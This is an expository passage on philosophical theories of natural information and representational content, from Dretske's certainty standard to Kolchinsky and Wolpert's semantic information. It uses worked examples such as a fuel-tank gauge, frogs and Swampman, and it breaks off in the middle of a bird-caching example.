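Another approach replaces the probability with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Loewer proposed a version in 1983, and the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin developed the idea in 2006. Roughly, a reading of Low carries the information that the tank is Low if the needle would not have read Low had the tank not been Low. As Scarantino notes, Cohen and Meskin keep the counterfactual from Dretske's lawful definition but drop the requirement that a law support it. Their account also avoids k and the problem of saying what kind of probability Dretske had in mind.

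A counterfactual concerns a single occasion, so it doesn't matter that the tank is Low only 1% of the time. In eleven out of twelve Low readings the tank is High, and the reading cannot carry the information that it is Low, because this account requires information to be true. In the twelfth, whether the reading carries that information depends on why the needle reads Low. If the float was moving freely, the needle would have read High had the tank been High, so the reading carries the information. If the float was stuck in the low position, the needle would have read Low anyway, so the reading was right by luck and doesn't carry the information. If the errors have no hidden cause and every reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, it is unclear whether there is any fact about what the needle would have read had the tank been High.

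Scarantino has objected that the account excludes some clear cases of information, including one of Dretske's. A peanut is under one of four shells. One player has already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty, and another has not. When both see that shell 3 is empty, only the first learns that the peanut is under shell 4. On the account, shell 3's being empty carries this information only if shell 3 would not have been empty had the peanut not been under shell 4. That seems false, because the peanut might instead have been under shell 1 or 2, and shell 3 would still have been empty. The account would then imply that shell 3's being empty doesn't carry the information even for the first player. Dretske's definition gives the right answer for both players, because k includes what each has seen.

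A defender of the counterfactual account can reply that shell 3 carries the same information for both players, and that the first player combines it with information from the other shells. This makes information independent of the receiver, but then the information a signal carries is no longer the same as what someone can learn from it.

### Correlations that hold locally

Millikan once defended a standard that tolerates imperfect correlations and sets no fixed minimum strength. Stegmann explains that the correlation must hold for a reason within some region or period. The reason may be a causal link or two independent processes that run in parallel. In the northern hemisphere, for example, magnetic north correlates with the direction of oxygen-poor water, and some marine bacteria use magnetic north to find that water. In Millikan's 2004 version, the correlation must also be strong enough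 to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through natural selection or learning.

Even a weak correlation can meet this condition if mistakes are costly. Suppose missing a Low tank costs fifty times as much as an inspection, and an inspection always prevents the loss. Without a reading, the expected loss is 0.01 × 50, or half the cost of an inspection, so inspecting is not worthwhile. After a Low reading, it rises to 0.083 × 50, or about four times the cost of an inspection. An engineer could therefore learn to inspect the tank after every Low reading, even though the tank would be High eleven times out of twelve.

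Stegmann notices that the condition is in the past tense, so on this interpretation there is no local information until someone has learned to respond to the needle, even though the correlation already exists. Millikan also requires that the particular sign be connected in the usual way with what it signifies. A Low reading in a High tank therefore carries no information that the tank is Low, even for an experienced engineer. Stegmann objects that this abandons the idea that correlation is enough. If readings carry information because they belong to a type that correlates with the level, mistaken readings should carry it too, since they belong to the same type.

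### Any change in probability

Scarantino's own standard is much weaker. A signal r carries information about s being F, relative to background data d, whenever

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

The background data need not be known to anyone. To measure the change, Scarantino uses the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. In the tank that is rarely Low, a Low reading gives

log₂ (0.083 / 0.01) = 3.06 bits for Low

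log₂ (0.917 / 0.99) = −0.11 bits for High

Averaging this quantity over all four combinations of level and reading gives the mutual information, 0.025 bits. A single Low reading can therefore greatly change the probability that the level is Low, even though the gauge carries very little information on average.

On Scarantino's view, a full description of the signal's content includes both the final probabilities and how the signal changed them. The Low reading strongly supports Low, in that it raises Low's probability, but the final probability of Low is still only 0.083. Dretske's "probably High" describes only the final probabilities, so it omits the fact that the reading made High less probable.

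This standard does not satisfy the xerox principle. In the chain of 90% gauges, each reading still changes the probability of the tank's level slightly, but in other chains the first fact can leave the probability of the last unchanged. When a fair die is rolled, learning that the result is even raises the probability that it is a 2 from 1/6 to 1/3, and learning that it is a 2 raises the probability that it is below 3 from 1/3 to 1. But learning that it is even leaves the probability that it is below 3 at 1/3.

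Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that a correlation is exploitable only if there is a region throughout which one state consistently raises, or consistently lowers, the probability of the other for a single underlying reason. The gauge qualifies, because the same mechanism links the level to the needle every time. Scarantino does not require a reason. Suppose every coin in somebody's pocket happens to be silver. Relative to background data that include this fact, learning that a coin is in that pocket carries the information that it is silver. But the correlation is unreliable, because putting a copper coin in the pocket would not make it silver.

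Stegmann's account of learning helps to explain the disagreement. Animals can learn or evolve a useful response to a correlation whether or not there is an underlying reason for it. The underlying reason matters when we ask whether the animal is justified in expecting the correlation to continue. Scarantino's standard is therefore adequate for describing what a signal lets us learn from past cases, but anyone who plans to rely on a gauge in the future needs Shea's standard.

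### Whether information must be true

The accounts give these verdicts on a Low reading in the tank that is Low 1% of the time:

| Account | Information about the tank being Low, if it is Low | The same, if it is High |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No | No |
| Cohen and Meskin | Yes, if the float was free | No |
| Millikan (local information) | Yes, if the correlation has shaped someone's use of the needle | No |
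| Shea | Yes | Yes |
| Scarantino | Yes | Yes |

Dretske holds that information must be true, so false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. In *Information Without Truth* (2010), Scarantino and Piccinini reject this requirement, partly because it does not fit how cognitive scientists and computer scientists use the word "information".

Scarantino illustrates the problem with requiring only that what a sign signifies be true and that the pattern behind it be non-accidental, as Millikan's more recent account does. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of having each of dengue, measles and flu. A fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99, leaves that of flu almost unchanged at 0.1001, and lowers that of dengue to 0.0001. If the patient turns out to have dengue, Millikan's account implies that the fever was a sign of dengue, although it made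 dengue a thousand times less likely. Requiring a sign to raise the probability of what it signifies avoids this result. But if the patient had flu, the fever would still be a sign of flu and not of measles, and nobody could have learned that from the fever.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between information *about* something and information *that* something is so. In 2007, Shea wrote that a signal carries the information *that* a condition obtains if it makes the condition more likely. Critics objected that this definition allows false natural information, and so blurs the line between natural information and representation. Scarantino objected that a signal that raised a probability from only 0.01 to 0.02 would, misleadingly, carry the information that the condition obtained. The Low reading is a similar case. Shea's 2018 definition covers only information about a state.

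With that wording, the probabilistic accounts can still treat information as true in a sense. When the tank is High and the needle reads Low, the reading carries the true information that Low is more probable than it was. None of the accounts in the table implies that the reading carries the false information that the tank is Low. The reading is mistaken only if it represents the tank as Low, and that takes more than a correlation.

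### How many systems each standard admits

By Dretske's standard, almost no natural signs carry information unless one is generous about channel conditions. A thin tree ring, for instance, does not carry the information that the year was dry, because it does not make a dry year certain. On the counterfactual account, the ring carries this information if the tree would have grown a thicker one in a wetter year, but not if insects would have kept it thin anyway. Local information is hard to compare with these accounts in strictness, because it allows weak correlations but, on Stegmann's interpretation, only where some user has come to rely on them. A tree ring in a forest that nobody had studied would carry no local information about rainfall for people.

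The probabilistic standards count far more correlations as information. If the needle were right 50.1% of the time at either level instead of 90%, a Low reading in the tank that is rarely Low would raise the probability of Low from 0.01 to 0.01004. That would be enough for both Scarantino and Shea, provided the same mechanism always produced the difference. Most physical influences are imperfect but few are exactly zero, so a standard this weak admits almost any pair of systems in which one affects the other or both have a common cause.

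If accidental correlations count as information, many pairs with no connection will count too. Suppose an engineer's log of 100 days shows that a tank was Low on 50 days and that a coin tossed once a day landed heads 50 times. The two records are uncorrelated only if exactly 25 of the heads fell on Low days, and the chance of that is about 16%. Otherwise, learning how the coin landed on a logged day changes the probability that the tank was Low that day. If 28 of the heads fell on Low days, for example, heads raises it from 0.5 to 0.56. By Scarantino's standard, the coin then carries information about the tank relative to the log, although it doesn't help predict the level on day 101.

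Shea's definition excludes the coin, because there is no underlying reason for the match, but it includes the 50.1% needle. Shea calls the definition "extremely liberal" and sets no general minimum strength. For Shea's purposes, a correlation is strong enough if it helps explain how a system came to do something useful and how it does so in varied conditions.

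## What a state carries information about, and how it can be wrong

A Low reading on the tank gauge correlates with much more than the water level. It correlates with the height of the float, which moves the needle, and with the recent rain that fed the tank. It also correlates with the weight on the tank's supports, because the water affects both, and with the pump that starts when the needle drops. Mental states also correlate with many things. Eliasmith (2000) observes in *How Neurons Mean* that when a dog causes someone's "dog" state, the photons that reach the eye and the dog's ancestors cause it too. According to Artiga and Sebastián in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye even raises the probability that the shops are open.

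A state can carry information about all these things at once. But if the state is a representation, a theory of representation has to explain why its content includes one of its many correlates and not the others. The theory also has to allow the state to occur when its content is false.

### The disjunction problem

If a mental state means whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Suppose that horses usually cause a certain state in someone, and that cows also cause it on dark nights. We would naturally say that the state means "horse", and that on dark nights this person mistakes cows for horses. But if the state's causes fix its content, it means "horse or cow", and it is true of the cow as well. Any other cause would become part of the content in the same way. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

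Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, notes that they sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. Either the call then falsely warns of a leopard, or it truly warns that a leopard or a cheetah is there. The call correlates with both animals in much the same way, so the correlation does not seem to settle which description is right. Dretske's demand for certainty doesn't settle it either, because a state that both horses and cows can cause makes neither certain, but may well make certain that one or the other is there.

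### Learning periods and asymmetric dependence

Dretske's own answer was that a state's content is fixed during a learning period. While someone is learning to recognise horses, the state comes to carry the information that a horse is present, and this becomes its content. Afterwards, the state can occur without a horse, and is then false. Cows seen on dark nights do not affect the content if they trigger the state only after the learning period.

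Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that the same difficulties arise within the learning period. On Dretske's theory, the information a state carries depends on what could have caused it as well as on what did. If a cow on a dark night would have caused the state during the lessons, the state carried only the information that a horse or a cow was present, even though by luck no such cow appeared. Dretske could treat daylight as one of the stable conditions of the lessons, but he would then need a reason for holding the light fixed that did not assume the learner was learning about horses.

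It is also hard to say when a learning period ends. Usher's (2004) *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics* describes cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that responded to cats after one round of training and to long-legged animals after another. If the first round fixed their content, the cells are now wrong whenever they respond to a long-legged animal that is not a cat. If the second round did, we need a rule for when a new round begins. Otherwise, a cell's first response to a cow on a dark night might count as the start of a new round instead of an error.

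Fodor's solution doesn't require a learning period. Cows cause the state only because horses do, since a cow sets it off by looking like a horse. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because the person got better glasses, horses would still cause it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a state means the thing whose link to it doesn't depend on other things' links to it.

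Fodor's test handles the cow well, but it gives an awkward result for the tank gauge. If someone cuts the wire between float and needle, neither the water nor the float affects the reading. If someone lifts the float out of the tank, the water no longer affects the reading, but lowering the float by hand still does. So the water's link to the needle depends on the float's link, and not the other way round. By this test, a Low reading means that the float is low, so the reading is true even when the float is stuck at the bottom of a full tank.

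Fodor replied that, in minds, a horse can cause the state by many routes. People recognise horses by sight, whinny, smell and hoofprints, so horses would still cause the state if any one of these routes failed. The gauge has only one route. Fodor's reply rules out any particular appearance of a horse as what the state is about, but all the routes presumably pass through some last group of neurons before the state, and the horse's link to the state depends on those neurons.

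It is also unclear what makes the dependence asymmetric. The obvious explanation, that people mistake cows for horses, is circular because it assumes that the state means "horse". Fodor can reply that the dependence only has to exist, whatever explains it. This avoids the circularity, but the theory then relies on much more than correlation, because we could not tell which link depends on which from how often horses and cows cause the state.

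### Content as a list of probability changes

The philosopher Brian Skyrms does not try to select a single item. In the 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms proposes that the content of a signal is the full list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Each entry is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, the same quantity that Scarantino uses. For a Low reading in the evenly balanced tank, the entries are:

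log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) = +0.85 bits for Low

log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32 bits for High

Skyrms treats an ordinary statement as a special case of such a list. If a signal reduces a state's probability to zero, the entry for that state is minus infinity. The signal's propositional content, the part that a sentence can express, is then that one of the remaining states is the actual one. An alarm call that ruled out everything except eagles and leopards would mean "eagle or leopard".

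A Low reading rules out neither level, so as a sentence it means only that the tank is Low or High. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, call this kind of summary vacuous. They prefer to list the probabilities after the signal, here 0.9 and 0.1. This is simpler, but the new probabilities alone don't show whether the signal changed anything, so Shea et al. add a rule that a signal has no informational content if it changes no probabilities.

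Birch proves that Skyrms's propositional content can never be false. A false signal would have to rule out a state and yet occur at least once in that state. But Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies in the population, so a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state. The full list of probability changes does not allow for error either, since a Low reading raises the probability of Low even when the tank is High.

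One could count a state as ruled out once its probability falls to, say, 0.1. A Low reading would then mean that the tank is Low, and would be false one time in ten. But Birch agrees with Dretske that information should be preserved under copying and conjunction, and no threshold of this kind guarantees this.

Birch instead takes the probabilities from a different population. In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Over time, senders and receivers may evolve towards a separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. Birch proposes that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's current state. A signal is false if it is sent now in a state that it would rule out at that equilibrium.

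Birch applies this to the Philip Sidney game. The sender is either healthy or needy and can send a signal that lowers its own payoff, and the other player decides whether to give it some water. Suppose the sender is needy half the time, and signals every time when needy but only half the time when healthy. A signal then raises the probability of need from 1/2 to 2/3, and in Skyrms's terms its propositional content is only "needy or healthy". For Birch, the signal means "needy" if only needy senders use it at the nearest separating equilibrium, so a healthy sender who uses it sends a false signal. The healthy sender need not be malfunctioning, since the deception may benefit it. This is partly why Birch does not explain error as the failure of a biological function.

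Birch accepts that the proposal gives no answer when it is unclear which equilibrium is nearest. Its answer also depends on how one divides up the states. A vervet that gives the leopard call at a cheetah may be sending a false signal if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but the signal is true if "large cat nearby" is a single state. The disjunction problem therefore comes back as a question about which states to compare. The account does not apply to the tank gauge, which has no evolving population of senders and receivers.

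### Content as the item with the most information

Others select whichever item has the closest statistical link to the state. Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. As Artiga and Sebastián set out the theory, a state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every other item Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ,

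P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ)

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

The first condition means that nothing else is as likely as the item to produce the state. The second means that no other state is as good evidence of the item. For example, dogs might set off both a "dog" state and a "mammal" state, but a dog is more likely to be present given the "dog" state, so only that state represents dogs.

This allows errors to be very common, as in the tank that is rarely Low. A Low level is nine times as likely as a High level to produce a Low reading. A Low level is also more probable after a Low reading than after a High reading. If the two levels are the only candidates, a Low reading represents the tank as Low, even though Low readings are usually wrong. Usher considers a similar case, a vulnerable animal whose "danger" state produces many false alarms, and regards such errors as a normal result of noise in the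 brain.

Usher's conditions concern particular states and items. Two related theories use mutual information, which averages over them. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and categories*, proposes that a neural response refers to the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence "under all stimulus conditions". Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a theory called maxMI, on which a state's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information. The candidates are limited to items that could help explain the ability under study, such as recognising faces.

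A calculation shows how far mutual information solves the disjunction problem. Someone meets twenty animals: five horses, four cows by day, one cow on a dark night, and ten animals of other kinds. The state occurs with every horse and the cow at night, but with no other animal.

| Candidate content | Mutual information with the state (bits) |
|---|---|
| Horse | 0.616 |
| Horse or cow | 0.396 |
| Horse, or cow on a dark night | 0.881 |

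"Horse" correlates better with the state than "horse or cow" does, because most cows do not cause the state. But "horse, or cow on a dark night" correlates best, because it matches the state perfectly.

Eliasmith answers that the level of light is one of the stimulus conditions, so it has to vary when we test a candidate and cannot be part of the candidate. This seems right for horses and cows, but it assumes that we can already distinguish kinds of thing from viewing conditions. Eliasmith suggests taking the conditions from other sciences, as physical variables such as distance and illumination that relate the object to the observer. So correlation fixes the content only after something else has narrowed down the candidates.

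Mimicry causes a different problem. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, which protects it from predators. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a predator whose "bee" state occurs with 60% of bees and 60% of droneflies. Bees then fail Usher's first condition, because droneflies are just as likely to produce the state.

If we use mutual information instead, the result depends on how common each insect is. In a meadow where 20% of the insects are bees, 30% are droneflies, and the rest never cause the state, the state carries 0.072 bits about whether an insect is a bee and 0.127 bits about whether it is a dronefly. If the two percentages were swapped, the state would carry more information about bees. Artiga and Sebastián object that killing some bees should not be able to change what an animal's mental state means. They also point out that the predator's behaviour would make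 no sense if the state meant "dronefly", because the predator would then be avoiding harmless food.

A defender could say that the state means "bee-looking thing", which is true of both bees and droneflies. That may be plausible for a simple predator, but Artiga and Sebastián reply that people can think about bees, and could still do so even if most of the insects they took for bees were droneflies.

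Usher's second condition also implies that if a tank has two gauges, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%, the less accurate gauge does not represent the level at all, because a Low reading on the better gauge is stronger evidence that the tank is Low. This is odd because brains often have more than one representation of the same thing, as when sight and hearing both track a moving object. Heemskerk's theory avoids this because it compares only the items that a state might represent, not the states that might represent them.

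### Why nearer causes carry more information

A more general difficulty comes from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that information about a source cannot increase along a causal chain. In the chain of 90% gauges, the first needle N₁ reads the tank T, and the second needle N₂ reads only the first. Once we know the first needle's reading, the level of the tank is no further help in predicting the second needle's. We can divide up the information that N₂ carries about the tank and the first needle together in two ways:

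I(N₂; N₁, T) = I(N₂; N₁) + I(N₂; T | N₁)

I(N₂; N₁, T) = I(N₂; T) + I(N₂; N₁ | T)

The last term in the first line is zero, and the last term in the second line cannot be negative. Therefore I(N₂; N₁) ≥ I(N₂; T), so the second needle carries at least as much information about the first needle as about the tank.

For the evenly balanced tank, the second needle carries 0.531 bits about the first needle and 0.320 bits about the tank. The difference of 0.211 bits is information about the first needle's mistakes, which the second needle tends to copy. If a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, the second needle represents the first needle and not the water. Usher's first condition also favours the first needle, because the probability that the second needle reads Low is 0.9 when the first needle reads Low and 0.82 when the tank is Low.

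The same reasoning applies to brains. Neuroscientists usually take cells in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual system, to represent faces. Artiga and Sebastián argue that these cells normally depend more closely on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, than on faces themselves. The cells would then represent that thalamic activity instead of faces.

Eliasmith foresaw this and added that the referent must lie outside the system, meaning the whole nervous system. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, object that this is circular. Eliasmith's rule excludes whatever belongs to the brain's computations, which they take to be defined over representations, so one would have to know what the brain represents before applying the rule. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because one can identify a nervous system by its anatomy. Their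 other objection is harder to answer. People can represent their own mental states, for example when they believe they are seeing something red, but Eliasmith's rule makes this impossible by definition. The rule also doesn't exclude nearer causes outside the nervous system, such as the light that reaches the eye.

But in some arrangements, a state carries more information about a distant cause than about any single nearer one. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be in either of two states, and three gauges each show the correct state 90% of the time, with independent errors. A final needle shows whatever the majority of the gauges show. The needle is right 97.2% of the time, and carries 0.816 bits about the tank but only 0.564 bits about any one gauge. This fits Fodor's point about recognising horses by several routes. The theorem still holds, because the three gauges together determine the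 needle, which carries a full bit about their combined state. So the needle carries the most information about the tank only if we exclude that combined state as a candidate.

Heemskerk uses the representation's function to limit the candidates. If an engineer wants to explain how a gauge and a pump keep a tank from running dry, the water level is a candidate and the first needle is not. Artiga and Sebastián are sympathetic to using functions in this way, but they wonder what role information then has. If a state depends most closely on something near but has the function of representing something distant, the function seems to determine the content.

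According to Heemskerk, Shea rejects maximal mutual information (maxMI) partly because what a state carries most information about may not explain why the behavior it causes succeeds. If an animal's internal state correlates with a predator and makes the animal run, the predator's presence explains why running helped, even if the state carries more information about a shape or a sound. Heemskerk replies that Shea is explaining why the animal has the state at all, whereas maxMI is meant to explain how the animal's brain performs the task. If both are right, the state may have a different content in each explanation, and there may be no single answer to what it "really" represents.

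### Egan's view that content is a gloss

Heemskerk's main argument for maxMI is that cognitive neuroscientists already rely on it without stating it. One common method is to show an animal many images and average those that made a neuron fire. If the images follow a bell-shaped distribution, and some other mild conditions hold, this average picks out the feature with which the neuron shares the most mutual information. For other kinds of image, researchers can search directly for the most informative features. These methods show which features best predict a neuron's activity, but they don't by themselves show that the neuron represents those features.

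The philosopher Frances Egan denies that neuroscience contains any theory of content, even an unstated one. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates Egan's view with the example of a researcher who reports that certain neurons represent faces. The neurons' activity also varies with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. The researcher chooses "face" because readers want to know how people recognise faces. Egan calls this label a gloss, which helps readers see why the research matters but is not part of the explanation.

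For Egan, the explanation consists of the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and facts about what the mechanism's states normally vary with. David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, includes mechanisms that detect edges by applying a mathematical operation to the image. Egan argues that they would perform the same operation in surroundings where we would assign them different content. On this view, we can explain a wrong reading on the tank gauge by saying that the float stuck, without deciding what the reading means. Calling the reading false adds only that we were using the gauge to measure the water level.

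Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be part of an explanation, and argues that some research meets them. The first is that scientists must classify states partly by their content, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. The second is that a natural relation must determine the content, rather than what the researcher finds useful to say. Heemskerk's example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of how cells in monkeys' visual cortex encode faces. Each cell's response depended on where a face lay along one dimension of shape and appearance. Heemskerk argues that what the cells can distinguish, and what later stages can decode from them, determine their content.

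This answer works well for technical contents such as a position along one of those dimensions, but less well for everyday ones such as "face". Heemskerk allows that the broader descriptions at the beginning and end of a scientific paper may be only a gloss. Egan could also accept everything that Chang and Tsao found, since the explanation, as Egan describes it, already includes facts about what a cell's activity varies with. To show that one of those facts gives the cell its content, Heemskerk needs evidence about how later stages use the cell's activity, because the cell's correlation with the face would be the same even if nothing decoded that activity.

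## Testing whether a system uses the information it carries

Suppose a tank has two identical gauges. One starts a pump when its needle drops, while the other controls nothing and is never read. Both needles show the level correctly 90% of the time, but only the gauge with the pump helps keep the tank from running dry. Any measure of correlation between needle and level gives the same value for both gauges, because both needles have the same joint probabilities with the level. The gauges differ in their use, which is the causal contribution of a correlation to what a system does or to its survival.

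Living things contain many correlations like the one in the locked room. McGregor (2025), in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, gives the example of carbon isotopes. Maize and sorghum contain more carbon-13 than rice and wheat, and the isotope passes into the animals that eat these plants. An animal's flesh therefore carries information about the local plants, but as far as anyone knows, this information doesn't affect the animal's behavior. Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, points out that correlations are especially easy to find in the brain, where so many cells are connected that almost any two will be correlated to some degree. Finding one more correlation therefore reveals very little about how the brain works.

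Many theorists therefore require that a system use a correlation before they count the correlation as meaningful. A historical test of use involves finding out why the system has the state, and in particular whether natural selection or learning favoured it because of what it correlates with. An interventional test involves breaking the correlation and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. The two tests usually agree but can give different results. Suppose an engineer installed a gauge to control a water pump, and a mechanic later put the pump on a timer. The gauge passes the historical test because of why the engineer installed it, but it fails the interventional test because scrambling its readings would no longer affect the water.

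### What selection or learning favoured

Dretske proposed a historical account in the 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. As Shea presents it, the account concerns instrumental conditioning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Suppose a light comes on when there is a peanut on the right, and an animal that reaches to the right gets the peanut. The reward strengthens the link between seeing the light and reaching because the light correlates with the peanut. The internal state that forms this link therefore represents a peanut on the right. The light also correlates with the position of the experimenter's hand on the switch, but that correlation is not why reaching was rewarded.

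This account covers only one kind of learning, so it does not apply to behaviour that an animal inherits, whereas Millikan's account does. She starts from the consumer of a state, the part of the system that responds to it. The state's content is the condition that explains why the consumer's response helped ancestors to survive and reproduce. Honeybees are the standard example. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and two seconds of waggling in a certain direction might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights helped past colonies when there was nectar where the bees arrived. So the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, and it is false if there is none there.

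Errors can be very common on this account. Few sperm fertilise an egg, but sperm exist because some do. Similarly, a state can represent a danger that is absent nine times out of ten, provided that responding to it saved enough ancestors when the danger was real. The account therefore avoids the problem of the predator whose "bee" state would change its meaning if someone killed some of the bees.

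Shea has two main worries about applying Millikan's account to brains. The first is that brain circuits have feedback loops and connections that skip stages, so it is often hard to find a separate consumer. The second is about what learned states represent. Someone who has heard a loon sing a few times will recognise the song, thanks to a general ability to learn patterns of sound. Evolution favoured that ability because finding patterns is useful, but this doesn't settle whether the new state represents loons, that particular loon, or a pattern of sound.

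In Shea's own theory, a task function is an outcome that a system reaches reliably, from different starting points and despite disturbances, and that has a suitable history. The history is suitable if natural selection or learning favoured the outcome, if the outcome helped the system itself to persist, or if someone designed the system to produce it. A few rounds of learning can be enough. A state represents a condition if the correlation between them directly explains how the system reaches such an outcome. Shea does not need to identify a consumer.

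### The frog that snaps at dark specks

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, usually flies but also pellets that an experimenter throws. The state that triggers the snap correlates with flies, dark specks and a pattern of light on the frog's retina, so philosophers have long disagreed about what it represents.

Fodor argued that selection history cannot settle whether a frog's state represents flies or dark specks. If every dark speck that ancestral frogs caught was a fly, then selection favoured catching flies and catching specks equally. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and black, and they would have starved on pellets. So the state does not represent specks, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

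The pattern on the retina is harder to rule out as what the frog's state represents, because a state tends to carry more information about its nearer causes. Shea does so by asking which correlation directly explains how frogs catch flies. The state's correlation with the retinal pattern helps to explain this only because the pattern correlates with a fly at a certain place. The state's correlation with the fly explains the catch without this extra step, even if that correlation is weaker.

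"Fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success about equally well, so Shea describes the content as something "flyish" at a certain location. This imprecision seems acceptable because English words draw finer distinctions than a frog's nervous system needs, and there is little reason to trust anyone's intuitions about what a frog's retinal cells represent.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a less comfortable case, imaginary animals called kimus. Kimus are drawn to the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk. Selection favoured this attraction because it keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. Pietroski thinks it obvious that a kimu represents something red and has no thoughts about snorfs, which it may never have met. Shea accepts that a sufficiently simple kimu would represent the direction that is free of snorfs, and suspects that people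 resist this because they imagine kimus having conscious experiences of red.

### Swampman

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and reaches for apples just as that person would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so by a historical test none of his states represents anything. Many people find this hard to believe. An argument also supports their intuition: whatever moves Swampman's arm towards the apple is inside him now, and it would move the arm the same way whatever had happened in the past.

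Shea accepts the conclusion for simple systems and defends it with two swamp machines. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser just as reliably lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If a random fault made Catcher behave exactly like Misser, nothing about the machine's present dispositions would determine whether it was failing to catch objects or succeeding at glancing them off its hand. Its dispositions therefore don't settle whether it has misjudged an object's path when it drops one. Representations are supposed to explain success when they are correct and failure when they are incorrect. At the moment of its creation the machine can neither succeed nor fail, so there is nothing for its representations to explain.

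This changes once the machine has a history. If catching things has kept Catcher running, or has trained it to catch better, catching is one of its task functions and dropping things is a failure. A swamp creature would therefore begin to represent things soon after it started to learn. A theory based only on evolutionary functions implies that the creature would represent nothing even after a long life, which is much harder to accept.

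Shea's reply works best for machines. Shea limits the theory to unconscious states in fairly simple systems, and allows that a swamp human might have genuine representations from the start because of consciousness or a more sophisticated mind. The reply therefore leaves the objection unanswered for humans, the case where most people find it persuasive.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths proposes instead that a state's function is whatever it will contribute to reproduction. Swampman could then have functions immediately. Shea objects that almost any effect would be beneficial in some surroundings, and that only history can determine which surroundings count. A future benefit also cannot help cause what the animal does now.

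### Scrambling a correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted a definition of semantic information that would apply to any physical system, whatever its origin. They define it as the part of a system's correlation with its environment that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its existence. One can calculate it in four steps.

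The first step is to divide the world into a system X and an environment Y, and to choose a timescale τ and an initial joint distribution p(x₀, y₀). This distribution determines the initial mutual information between X and Y.

The next step is to choose a viability function, a measure of how far the system still exists at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy:

V = −H(X_τ)

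Low entropy is necessary for survival but does not guarantee it. It is necessary because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living bacterium. If the bacterium's state at time τ could be almost anything, it is very unlikely to be one of the living states.

The third step is to scramble the correlation. One replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀) p(y₀), which keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random. Both versions then run forward under the same laws until time τ. The value of the information is the difference in viability:

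ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

A full scramble shows whether the correlation matters, but not which part of it matters. The last step is therefore to try partial scrambles, each of which sorts the environment's states into groups and lets the system's state depend only on the group. The semantic information is the least mutual information that a partial scramble can preserve while leaving viability at time τ unchanged. Dividing it by the original mutual information gives the semantic efficiency, which lies between 0 and 1.

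Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the test informally to three cases. If someone swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has very little value. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm ocean and cool air above it would be no more likely to dissipate within an hour, so their information about their surroundings also has very little value. But birds that remember where they have hidden food would be more likely to die within a year if they were moved to random forests, so their information has a high value.

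Whether a hurricane counts as using information depends partly on which environments the test includes. A hurricane over a cold sea would soon weaken, but every environment in the example has warm water, so the scramble never puts a hurricane over a cold sea. The hurricane's need for warmth therefore does not count as a use of information.

The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as a way for information to misrepresent the world. But this is a defect in how the bacterium generally responds, whereas the problem in the last section was how a state could be wrong on one occasion. In *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, Rovelli adapts the same model to single errors. If a state that normally takes a bacterium to food on the left occurs when the food is on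 the right, the information in that state is untrue.

### A bird that remembers two things

A made-up example shows how partial scrambles work. A bird has hidden all its food in an oak or a pine, with equal probability, and has time to search only one. It remembers which tree it used. Its brain also stores whether the day is wet or dry. Wet and dry days are equally likely, and the weather is independent of the tree and never affects the bird's survival. The bird therefore has 2 bits of mutual information with its environment. Viability here is the bird's probability of surviving the winter, which is 0.9 if it searches the right tree and 0.3 if it searches the wrong one.

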